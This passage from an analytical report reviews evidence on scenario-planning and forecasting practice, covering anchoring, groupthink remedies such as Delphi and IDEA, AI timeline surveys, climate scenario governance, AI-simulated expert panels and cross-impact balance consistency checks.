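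Triggers need definitions as precise as those of forecasting questions. In June 2026, GO-Science cited early signs that AI could soon complete software tasks lasting weeks, but the test it cited counts a task as one AI can complete if it succeeds about 50% of the time. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's AI could reliably handle only research tasks that took a person minutes. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the first trigger had been reached, depending on which tasks and success rate they used. Outsiders would find the second trigger even harder to check, because AI companies hold most of the data.

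Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already reached milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, such as passing professional exams, and none of them changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. A trigger that only starts a review avoids locking a government into a bad response, but the government could still hold the review and then do nothing. If AI transforms society in the late 2020s, yearly reviews will be too slow, and a government that waits for a trigger before preparing may not have enough time.

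## Which practices reduce anchoring?

Writers can distort a scenario set by relying too heavily on today's trend, the first number anyone mentions, the first draft of a story, or the previous edition of the set. People usually move away from such anchors, but not far enough.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students 20 weeks of invented sales figures for each of six products and asked them to forecast the next week. The figures were random noise added to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the sales graphs missed by 17 units on average, while those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed by 23 or 24. When sales had just risen, students seemed to believe the best case and discount the worst case, so they mistook a random rise for a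 trend. Giving them both scenarios strengthened their anchoring on the recent trend when it should have weakened it. The scenarios didn't make students more aware of uncertainty either, since nearly all their estimates of how much sales varied were too low, with or without scenarios.

Whoever asks the question can supply the first number. For example, when Ho and colleagues asked experts about emissions in 2100, every page of the questionnaire showed the SSPs' figures. Early material can also affect a whole story. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first saw real but one-sided views of the business environment, which dramatically changed the scenarios they then developed. A briefing paper at the start of a workshop could easily have the same effect.

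### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence, although consultants promote it as a cure. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students picked strategic issues, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a forecast with a range for each. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. The experiment had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question for longer.

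In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 psychology students read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or none, and then make forecasts for the next fifty years on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate. Reading any scenario made the students more confident, and those who read two were no less confident than those who read one.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a project described as having a 70% chance of success but reject the same project described as having a 30% chance of failure. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though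 the students rated that quality themselves.

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies for company executives, public planners and other freight experts. Experts at two of the workshops judged whether to build particular roads, railways and port facilities. They gave their judgments before the workshop, after a morning spent on one assigned scenario, and again after hearing how the projects fared in the other scenarios.

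At one of these workshops, held at an ocean port, experts changed 69% of their judgements between the first round and the last, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The morning session shifted their judgements towards whichever scenario they had been given. When a group found a project useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% for all projects. The morning session alone would therefore have left experts with a new anchor. Experts changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain of.

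At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. They recommended the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, in 65% of cases before seeing any scenarios and in 50% afterwards. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Answering the same questions twice could explain some of the changes, but not why the changes followed the assigned scenario.

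The most damaging result for scenario planning comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert forecasting. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. Their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into many scenarios with different election results, referendum outcomes and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average.

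"Foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who combine many ideas and readily change their minds, reached 209%. They normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, and that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that never happened.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then imagines four ways it could break up and gives each 15%, without changing the 80%, so the total is 140%. Dividing each probability by 1.4 leaves a 43% chance of a break-up, more than twice her original estimate. When Tetlock's foxes corrected their totals, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

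### Why the results differ

The researchers measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main finding concerns how confident people felt. A person can give a wide range and still feel very sure of it. Kuhn and Sniezek did find that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain their students were. Phadnis and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons: only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects.

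Imagining a future in detail may make it seem more likely, which would also explain much of the disagreement. Schoemaker argues that scenario planning uses this bias to counteract overconfidence. That should help people whose ranges are too narrow, but it can harm people who already take many possibilities seriously, as Tetlock's foxes did. This bias would also explain why the transport experts moved towards the scenario they had just spent a morning on.

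If so, scenario exercises should be better at getting people to consider a neglected option than at improving their probability estimates. *Overcoming strategic persistence* supports the claim about neglected options. In a business simulation where players had to change strategy to succeed, those who used multiple scenarios found it easier to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

Training can prevent some of the harm to probability estimates. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or neither. The scenario training encouraged people to imagine more futures, but also warned them against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100% and against predicting too much change. The probability training taught people to start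 from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Both improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

Training improved forecasts modestly. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. But each course took only about 45 minutes, so a scenario team could easily take both.

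### How wording moves AI forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a question can influence its answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. They randomly gave each respondent one of two versions:

- *Fixed probabilities*: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such machines?
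- *Fixed years*: how likely are such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years?

Both versions of the question ask for points on the same curve. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 and a 34% chance by 2050. A respondent with a settled view would describe the same curve in either version, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the technology stays the same. One likely reason is that each version supplies its own anchors. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years listed, for instance, may take these as sensible dates to consider.

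A wording effect this large can hide real changes of opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, which is about as much as a change of wording can produce.

Describing the technology differently changes forecasts much more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in a 2016 survey, the median forecast for human-level AI was 45 years on one question and 120 years on another, which the survey's designers had worded to be logically equivalent.

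Forecasters may also anchor on a customary number of years from the present. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", in which people tend to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the prediction. The evidence comes from a small set of historical predictions, and many recent forecasts have much shorter timelines.

Scenario teams use both kinds of question. The British and OECD teams asked what AI could do by 2030, while the AI Futures Project publishes the year by which it thinks a milestone has an even chance of being reached. Some of their apparent disagreement could come from this difference in framing. A team could easily check whether framing affects its own experts by asking each of them both versions and discussing any answers that don't match.

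### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Private estimates.** Participants can write down their own drivers, numbers and rough storylines before they see a draft. The priming studies suggest that this order matters, although they did not test this remedy. Participants should share their work once everyone has written something down. In the forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues found that people who could see the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone. An organiser who keeps the first estimates can also see how much each person later changed them. Ho and colleagues could have asked for emissions estimates before showing the SSPs.

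Goodwin and colleagues note that having to give a single forecast probably makes people more overconfident, because they use it as an anchor when they estimate a range. Organisers can instead ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first, and ask different people for each. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites an experiment in which asking different people for the two ends produced wider ranges than asking one person for both. People who think about only one end probably look for different evidence.

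Considering extremes may reduce anchoring only if participants come up with them themselves. Goodwin's students read extreme scenarios that someone else had written, and their estimates of uncertainty did not improve. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who read a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them.

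The OECD team built its scenarios around the current trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and a measurement soon exceeded all four. If the team had first asked how long a task AI could conceivably complete by 2030, and then how AI might get there, it might have included a faster scenario.

Experiments support **listing every possibility** when making numerical estimates. Haran's dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University tests a procedure that divides the whole range of possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each, with the total fixed at 100%. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Tetlock's experts also considered many possibilities, but the total of their probabilities was not fixed, so it could rise as they went along. The choice of intervals can also become an anchor, because people tend to give each one a similar probability.

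For storylines, the equivalent is to list all the combinations of drivers before anyone drafts a story, as the British and Brussels teams did, so that no combination is favoured because someone thought of it first. *Polyscene*, the planning software by Abdelwahed and colleagues, also generates the events that lead to each outcome. It does not rank the outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar ones.

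In a test that began with relations among six countries at the start of 2021, the software's scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include those three only about 2% of the time. However, the researchers built the test after the wars had started, and knowing about them could have influenced which countries and events they included. A complete list of combinations also protects only against anchoring within the chosen drivers. If the team copied the drivers from an earlier report, every combination is still built from that report's drivers.

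**Several starting points.** Two groups can begin from different drafts or different opening situations. If their scenarios end up far apart, the starting point probably had a strong influence. In the transport workshops, groups with different scenarios judged the same projects differently, as intended. Climate modellers similarly compared SSP3 and SSP5 for their highest-emissions scenario and found that the choice made little difference to emissions. The AI Futures Project threw away its story and started again, but the same people wrote the new version and may have kept many of the same assumptions.

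A team can **decide in advance when it will next rebuild its framework from scratch**, instead of waiting until the old one looks wrong. The evidence is indirect. The simulation game suggests that imagining other futures helps people abandon a failing strategy, but it did not test a schedule. The argument for a fixed date is that people who have invested in a framework are poor judges of when it has failed.

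### Updating an old framework or starting again

When GO-Science updated the British government's AI scenarios in 2026, it started from the critical uncertainties it had chosen in 2023. It reviewed them, decided that they still captured the main uncertainties, and "broadly kept them the same". It did make job displacement a separate uncertainty, move constraints on AI development from the ownership uncertainty to the capability one, and rename several others, changing "safety" to "security", for example.

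People revising a finished list are likely to make changes like these, because splitting or renaming an item is easier than proposing a different list. The British team also organised its new evidence under the old headings, which makes a missing heading hard to notice. CFG, the Brussels think tank, made the automation of AI research one of its nine questions, but the British set has no separate axis for it, even though this automation could determine how fast everything else changes. The British team might have reached the same six uncertainties if it had started afresh, but a review of the old list can't show whether it would have.

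Keeping a framework has benefits. GO-Science wants its scenarios to be a shared baseline across government, and departments that tested policies against the 2023 set can repeat the exercise without learning a new scheme. But the two editions are less comparable than they look, because the team redefined the ends of its scales. A capability score of 3, for example, has a different meaning in the new set.

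Comparability matters more in climate research, where hundreds of teams use the same numbers. If SSP2 described a completely different society, researchers could not easily combine new studies with older ones. But reusing the SSPs has not made old and new studies fully comparable, because experts revised the population and income tables in 2024. Revising the tables also does not fix the storylines, which hardly mention AI.

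A team can start afresh without discarding the old set. A small group that did not work on the previous edition could draw up its own list of drivers before reading the old one. If the two lists match, the team has more reason to keep its framework. If they don't, it could publish one or two new scenarios alongside the old set for one edition, so that users can see what difference the change makes. A government office could do this in a few workshops, and would probably need to repeat it every year for AI. Climate researchers would have to start several years before the next round of model runs, because nobody can use new storylines until they have new population and income tables.

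## Who takes part, and which practices reduce groupthink?

A new team brings new ideas only if its members don't rely on the same data, theories and colleagues as the previous team. This is hard to arrange for climate and AI scenarios because few people know how to build them.

### The climate modellers

In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr looked at the 64 people who wrote the design paper for the newest climate scenarios or created the accompanying dataset. Twenty-one had co-written at least one of the 13 papers that established the RCPs and SSPs. Five, including two of the three scientists who now chair ScenarioMIP, had worked on every earlier stage. Of the dataset's 29 creators, 16 work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The 64 people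 come from 36 institutions, including 15 in Europe, six in the United States, two in Africa, two in India and one in China.

Pielke is a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, and he co-wrote the 2020 study that found the IPCC's baselines had overstated economic growth. He complains that he could find no public terms of reference for the scenario designers, no procedure for choosing them and no rules on conflicts of interest, though he alleges no wrongdoing. The European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare their financial interests every year. Pielke thinks climate scenarios need similar rules because central banks, among others, rely on work by the same modellers. ClimateWorks, a foundation that funds efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, has paid for some of the banks' scenarios.

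Some overlap is inevitable in a field that Pielke himself puts at about 200 specialists, and two-thirds of the 64 had not written any of the earlier papers. Returning authors also know the models' weaknesses better than newcomers would. The two large institutes dominate the dataset partly because IIASA coordinates the processing of emissions data. But the seven marker runs came from seven teams, only two of which are based at these institutes.

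Contrary to Pielke's claim, the public could comment. The designers asked for comments in 2024, and their paper later went through public review. His point about governance is stronger. The panel that runs CMIP had already acknowledged part of it in March 2025, when it reported a need for more consistent governance and proposed discussing a mandate for the "informal consortium" that produces its datasets.

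Researchers in India have criticised what the scenarios assume about poorer countries. Pielke reports that Tejal Kanitkar and two colleagues examined 556 scenarios from the IPCC's 2022 report. In every one, income per person in 2050 was still below the world average in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia, which together hold 60% of the world's population. Kanitkar's team connects this to most of the scenarios having come from modellers in richer countries.

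The result is unsurprising as a projection, because a region with a quarter of the world's average income would have to grow about 4.7% a year faster than the world as a whole to catch up in 30 years. Growth in several developing regions had, if anything, been slower than the baselines projected. But a collection of 556 scenarios could include a few in which incomes converge quickly, and governments that use the collection to discuss who should cut emissions would learn something from them. Recruiting modellers from more countries might not be enough to produce such scenarios, because modelling teams generally take their income figures from the same shared tables.

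### Shared advisers and data in AI scenarios

The AI teams consulted many people, but often the same ones. GO-Science drew on more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for its 2023 work. CFG, the Brussels think tank, says it consulted 20 experts and names 18. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, wrote *AI 2027*. Two others, Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, wrote the OECD's scenarios. Three are senior fellows at CFG. CFG also thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, for contributing experts, but lists nobody with that affiliation.

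CFG's staff also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. The network's members, mostly from civil society organisations, meet regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. The criticism helps them find mistakes, but the meetings can spread an idea through the group before anyone has worked out an alternative.

The teams also share data. CFG took its historical figures for training runs from the research group Epoch AI and its measure of automated research from METR. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s forecasts of computing power as an upper bound for its own. GO-Science and the AI Futures Project rely on METR's measurements too. This is reasonable because few other organisations publish comparable data. But if METR's tests make AI look more independent than it is in ordinary work, all of these scenarios will contain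 the same error.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They also find that the field has few independent models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. The team did get feedback on their own report from more than one camp. The acknowledgments list Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, who each produced a well-known AI forecast, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will change society slowly.

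A simple formula shows how much correlation matters. If *n* experts are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

If the correlation between experts is 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 70 provide as much as just under two. If the correlation is 0.1, 70 experts provide as much as almost nine. A team with 70 advisers would gain far more from finding some who use different evidence than from adding another 70 like them. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI experts, so these values are only illustrative.

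### What the British public said

For its 2023 set, GO-Science also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to find out what members of the public thought of the scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, choosing them for a range of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended two workshops. In the first, held in person, they discussed how much weight the UK should give to AI's safety, its capability, how widely people use it and the constraints on its development. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the risks, benefits and plausibility of each, and discussed the first question again. In the second workshop, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis and discussed who should do what.

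The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be useful, but with safety measures in place before its capability increased. Their favourite scenario was "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow. One participant liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They considered widespread job losses inevitable and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible, but disagreed about whether AI would disappoint.

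The format probably affected these answers. GO-Science had left largely favourable futures out of the set, and acknowledges that this may have made risks easier to discuss than benefits. Facilitators reminded participants of this several times. Participants had also expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios, so the scenarios were not the only reason for their caution.

One of the participants' objections was that they could not see how the economy in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. The 2026 set includes a scenario in which this problem almost cancels out the economic gains from AI. There is no evidence that the workshops inspired it, but people without expertise had noticed a question that a storyline about automation has to answer.

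The workshops took place after GO-Science had written the scenarios, so participants could judge them but had no say in the critical uncertainties. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment interviewed about 70 people before drafting anything, although they were leaders, not ordinary citizens. GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked, and that the experts it spoke to wanted a much larger public dialogue. Even with only 32 participants, the workshops could have influenced the scenario set if they had taken place a month earlier and asked people to list what they most wanted to know about the future of AI.

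### Estimating in private, then talking

Groupthink often begins when a senior or confident person speaks first. The *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, prevents this by keeping experts apart:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers in private.
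4. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing much, and then reports the average and the spread.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons, and better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. Many of these experiments used students and short factual questions, so they are weaker evidence about experts imagining the world in 2050. Delphi can also produce false agreement, because people who see they are far from the average may feel exposed and move towards it, even when they were right.

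CFG says its process included elements of Delphi. Its experts commented in writing on a draft and could join online discussions, but CFG does not describe private estimates or repeated rounds of scoring. The process as described is closer to ordinary peer review. The review did change the scenarios, but starting from a draft may have anchored the reviewers.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation. Experts first research the question and privately write down estimates, usually a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure they examine the reasons for the differences. They don't have to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these.

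Suppose five experts privately estimate the chance that a government will nationalise an AI company by 2030, and answer 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%. In the discussion, the fifth expert explains that she counted buying a minority stake as nationalisation, and the group agrees on a definition. She also mentions a precedent that the first expert had not known about. In a second private round, she lowers her estimate to 20% and he raises his to 10%, so the average falls from 19% to 12%. Without the discussion, the group would have averaged answers to two different questions. The second round is private because the others might otherwise simply follow whoever argued best.

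The protocol's developers tested it in the same geopolitical forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied and found that the second estimates were generally more accurate than the first. The tournament's questions were resolved within months. For a scenario set, the main benefit may be the list of disagreements left after the discussion, because each could become a separate storyline.

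Organisers can easily lose those disagreements again. In 2023 the OECD asked its expert group on AI futures to score 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions from 0 to 10 for importance and for how much governments could do about them. It also calculated how far the experts disagreed on each. But when staff drafted desirable and undesirable futures from the early results, they started from the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the upper half for what governments could do. An item that half the group scored 10 and the other half 2 would average 6 and rank below one that everybody scored 7, even though the contested item might have made the more useful scenario. Members of the group asked to explore their disagreements further, and some suggested repeating the survey later to see whether views had changed. The OECD said it would consider this.

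### Separate teams, open reviews and critics

Organisers can also give the same storyline to several teams that do not consult each other, which is routine in climate modelling. But separate teams can share an assumption, as many climate modellers did with the theory of cheap coal. Organisers therefore have to check who is on each team and where it gets its assumptions.

AI scenario writers have not yet seriously tried having separate groups work from the same storyline. One group could use METR's measurements, and another only company accounts, wages and employment figures. If both started from the storyline "AI automates most programming in 2027" and worked out the effects by 2030, the differences between their results would show which conclusions depend on the choice of evidence.

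Open review lets outsiders object, and published replies let anyone judge how the writers handled the objections. The newest climate scenarios went through this process because the journal that published their design paper posts reviewers' comments and the authors' replies online. CFG names its reviewers, but it collected their comments in internal notes, so readers can see a few of the changes it made but not the objections it rejected. Publishing the comments would have taken very little work, although some government reviewers might have been less frank.

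A team can also appoint a critic to argue against the draft, which gives a junior member permission to disagree with senior colleagues. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people came up with better and more original ideas when they faced someone who truly disagreed than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. A team that expects rapid AI progress should therefore invite a person who expects slow progress, and pay them for the time it takes to write a rival storyline. Sarma and colleagues also value structured disagreement above consensus.

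### A test of discussion between rival camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagree about AI can learn from each other. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who specialised in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

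Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that four months of discussion achieved so little because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that they could not be proved wrong for decades. Two findings fit this explanation. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

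Several participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement, describing slow exchanges of written messages with anonymous teammates. One recalled usually waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own argument. Another wanted to talk on calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously.

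A better format might not have helped much. The institute later ran a smaller project in which people concerned about AI and sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. A scenario team that averaged the two final figures would get about 10%, which neither group believes. The team would do better to let each side write a storyline and explain what the other is missing.

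By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
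| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on AI, but the same optimism about technology misled them on climate. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events.

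Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than belonging to either group did. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the middle of a class and the top sixth. But a median cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes, as the results on AI show.

The results do not show who is right about extinction, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A scenario team therefore can't pick the better forecasters and adopt their opinions about 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

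### Panels without people

Language models offer a cheaper way to hold a discussion. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five experts on a panel about Germany's energy transition. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but the panel had to reach one joint answer on each point.

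The simulated experts chose 15 drivers with three possible outcomes each, which gives 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. To find the consistent ones, the researchers used *cross-impact balance*. The panel scores how strongly each outcome of one driver promotes or hinders each outcome of another, from −3 to +3. In a consistent scenario, each driver's outcome is the one that the other drivers' outcomes support most. Suppose strong climate policy adds 2 points to fast construction of power lines, but public opposition subtracts 3, for a total of −1. If slow construction totals 1, it has more support, so a scenario with strong policy, public opposition and fast construction is inconsistent.

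Fifteen drivers require 1,890 such scores, which would exhaust most human panels. The software then ran 10,000 simulations of the years to 2050, with random changes to the scores. Next, the model played ten interest groups, including industry, trade unions and environmentalists, and in those roles chose one pathway. Finally, it played three modellers and turned the pathway into numbers. Human workshops rarely leave a detailed record, but here anyone can look up the reason for a score in more than 250,000 words of transcripts.

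The panel's disagreements are harder to trust. All five experts come from the same model, so they may share its gaps and mistakes, and telling them to argue produces the kind of acted dissent that worked less well in Nemeth's experiments. In the earlier formula, the correlation between their errors could be close to 1, which would make five experts worth little more than one. Randomly changing the scores shows whether a scenario survives small independent errors, but it doesn't remove shared ones. If the model overestimates how much strong policy speeds up construction, the simulations will be centred on that mistake.

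The instructions also influenced the outcome. Ross and Ross told the interest groups to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless they could justify an exception, and the groups chose one that does so. Ross and Ross did not compare their panel with a human one, so it is unclear whether people would have picked the same drivers or given similar scores.

Ross and Ross suggest that simulated panels could help poorer regions that cannot afford large scenario exercises, and could reduce the dominance of well-funded institutes. The low cost is an advantage. But a simulated farmer in Kenya can only reflect what the model has learned about Kenyan farmers, so simulated panels would not answer Kanitkar's criticism that people from these regions have too little say.

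Better models will not remove the problem of shared errors, because five copies of an excellent forecaster would still make the same mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now forecast as well as people.

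Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts. This might help, though models trained on similar text may still agree too often. Researchers could test this by having a human panel and models from several developers score the same 15 drivers, then comparing the scores. Until someone does this, a scenario team can safely use a simulated panel to look for drivers it has missed, as long as people write down their own list first.

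## How can one judge whether a scenario set is good?

A team can collect private estimates, publish its reviews and pay its critics, and still produce five scenarios that resemble each other or that nobody uses. Readers therefore need ways to test the scenarios as well as the method. Checking a set against later events takes years, so most tests have to be based on the scenarios themselves.

Some tests apply to each scenario and others only to the set as a whole. Five scenarios of rapid AI progress could each be plausible, consistent and relevant, but together they would not help a finance ministry prepare for slow progress.

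### Tests for a single scenario

Abdelwahed and colleagues had to define the usual criteria exactly, because their planning software, Polyscene, applies them automatically. They illustrate the definitions with a simplified version of the 1973 oil embargo, seen from the viewpoint of an oil company:

- A *plausible* scenario can happen, and its events make sense. Each action has to further the actor's own aims, answer something done to that actor, or prepare a later action that does one of these.
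- A *consistent* scenario never contains two facts that exclude each other. An oil cartel cannot keep an embargo in force after it has split up.
- A *relevant* scenario changes something the user cares about. A war that leaves the importing country as able to buy oil as before fails this test.
- A *challenging* scenario ends differently from what the organisation expects.

In this example, the software can build 14 sequences of up to three events, including one in which nothing happens. It returns two of them. In one, war leads to an embargo, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

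The last criterion, that scenarios be challenging, needs to hold for only some of the scenarios in a set. Requiring it of every scenario does harm because it rules out the surprise-free future that Wack considered essential.

Plausibility is largely a matter of judgement, but a reader can check whether a scenario's starting point matches current conditions. The integrated assessment modellers' consortium, IAMC, published rules for this in 2026. For one of the emissions figures, the rules exclude any model run that differs from the historical record by more than 20% in 2010, 2015 or 2020, or by more than 30% in 2025. Where historical sources disagree, the rules use the most lenient one. AI scenarios need the same check more often. For example, by the month the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was published, AI had already passed the scenario's 2030 level for software tasks.

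Whether a scenario set is relevant depends on who will use it. In 1998, climate modellers asked the writing team for the IPCC's SRES scenarios for three cases: central emissions, high emissions, and emissions low enough to stabilise the climate. The team gave them four scenarios and refused to call any of them central. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review of how several scenario sets were made and used, no climate modellers helped develop the scenarios, although the scenarios' most clearly specified use was in climate models.

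### Do the parts support each other?

The British and Brussels teams checked consistency by asking which outcomes could occur together, mostly comparing two at a time. This catches plain contradictions, but it can miss a combination that would not last even though every pair of outcomes in it is possible.

Cross-impact balance, which Ross and Ross used with their simulated panel, tests the whole combination of outcomes. Each outcome's effect on another gets a score from −3 to +3, and a combination passes if the other chosen outcomes support each one more than they support its alternatives. The method comes from ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, whose *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* describes energy, climate and sustainability research as the method's typical fields.

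This example has three drivers with two outcomes each: AI progress is fast or slow, adoption is wide or limited, and rivalry between the United States and China is intense or mild. The scores in this table are invented.

| If this is the case | Support for fast progress | Support for wide adoption | Support for intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −2 |
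| Wide adoption | +1 | – | +1 |
| Limited adoption | −1 | – | −1 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | −3 | – |
| Mild rivalry | 0 | +1 | – |

To keep the table short, the opposite outcome always gets the same score with the sign reversed, so fast progress gives limited adoption a score of −2. The −3 represents the idea that rival governments would keep the best AI systems for themselves.

The three drivers give eight combinations. For each, the next table shows the total support for fast progress, for wide adoption and for intense rivalry. A positive total favours that outcome and a negative total favours its opposite.

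| Combination | Fast progress | Wide adoption | Intense rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, wide, intense | +3 | −1 | +3 | Fails on adoption |
| Fast, wide, mild | +1 | +3 | +3 | Fails on rivalry |
| Fast, limited, intense | +1 | −1 | +1 | Passes |
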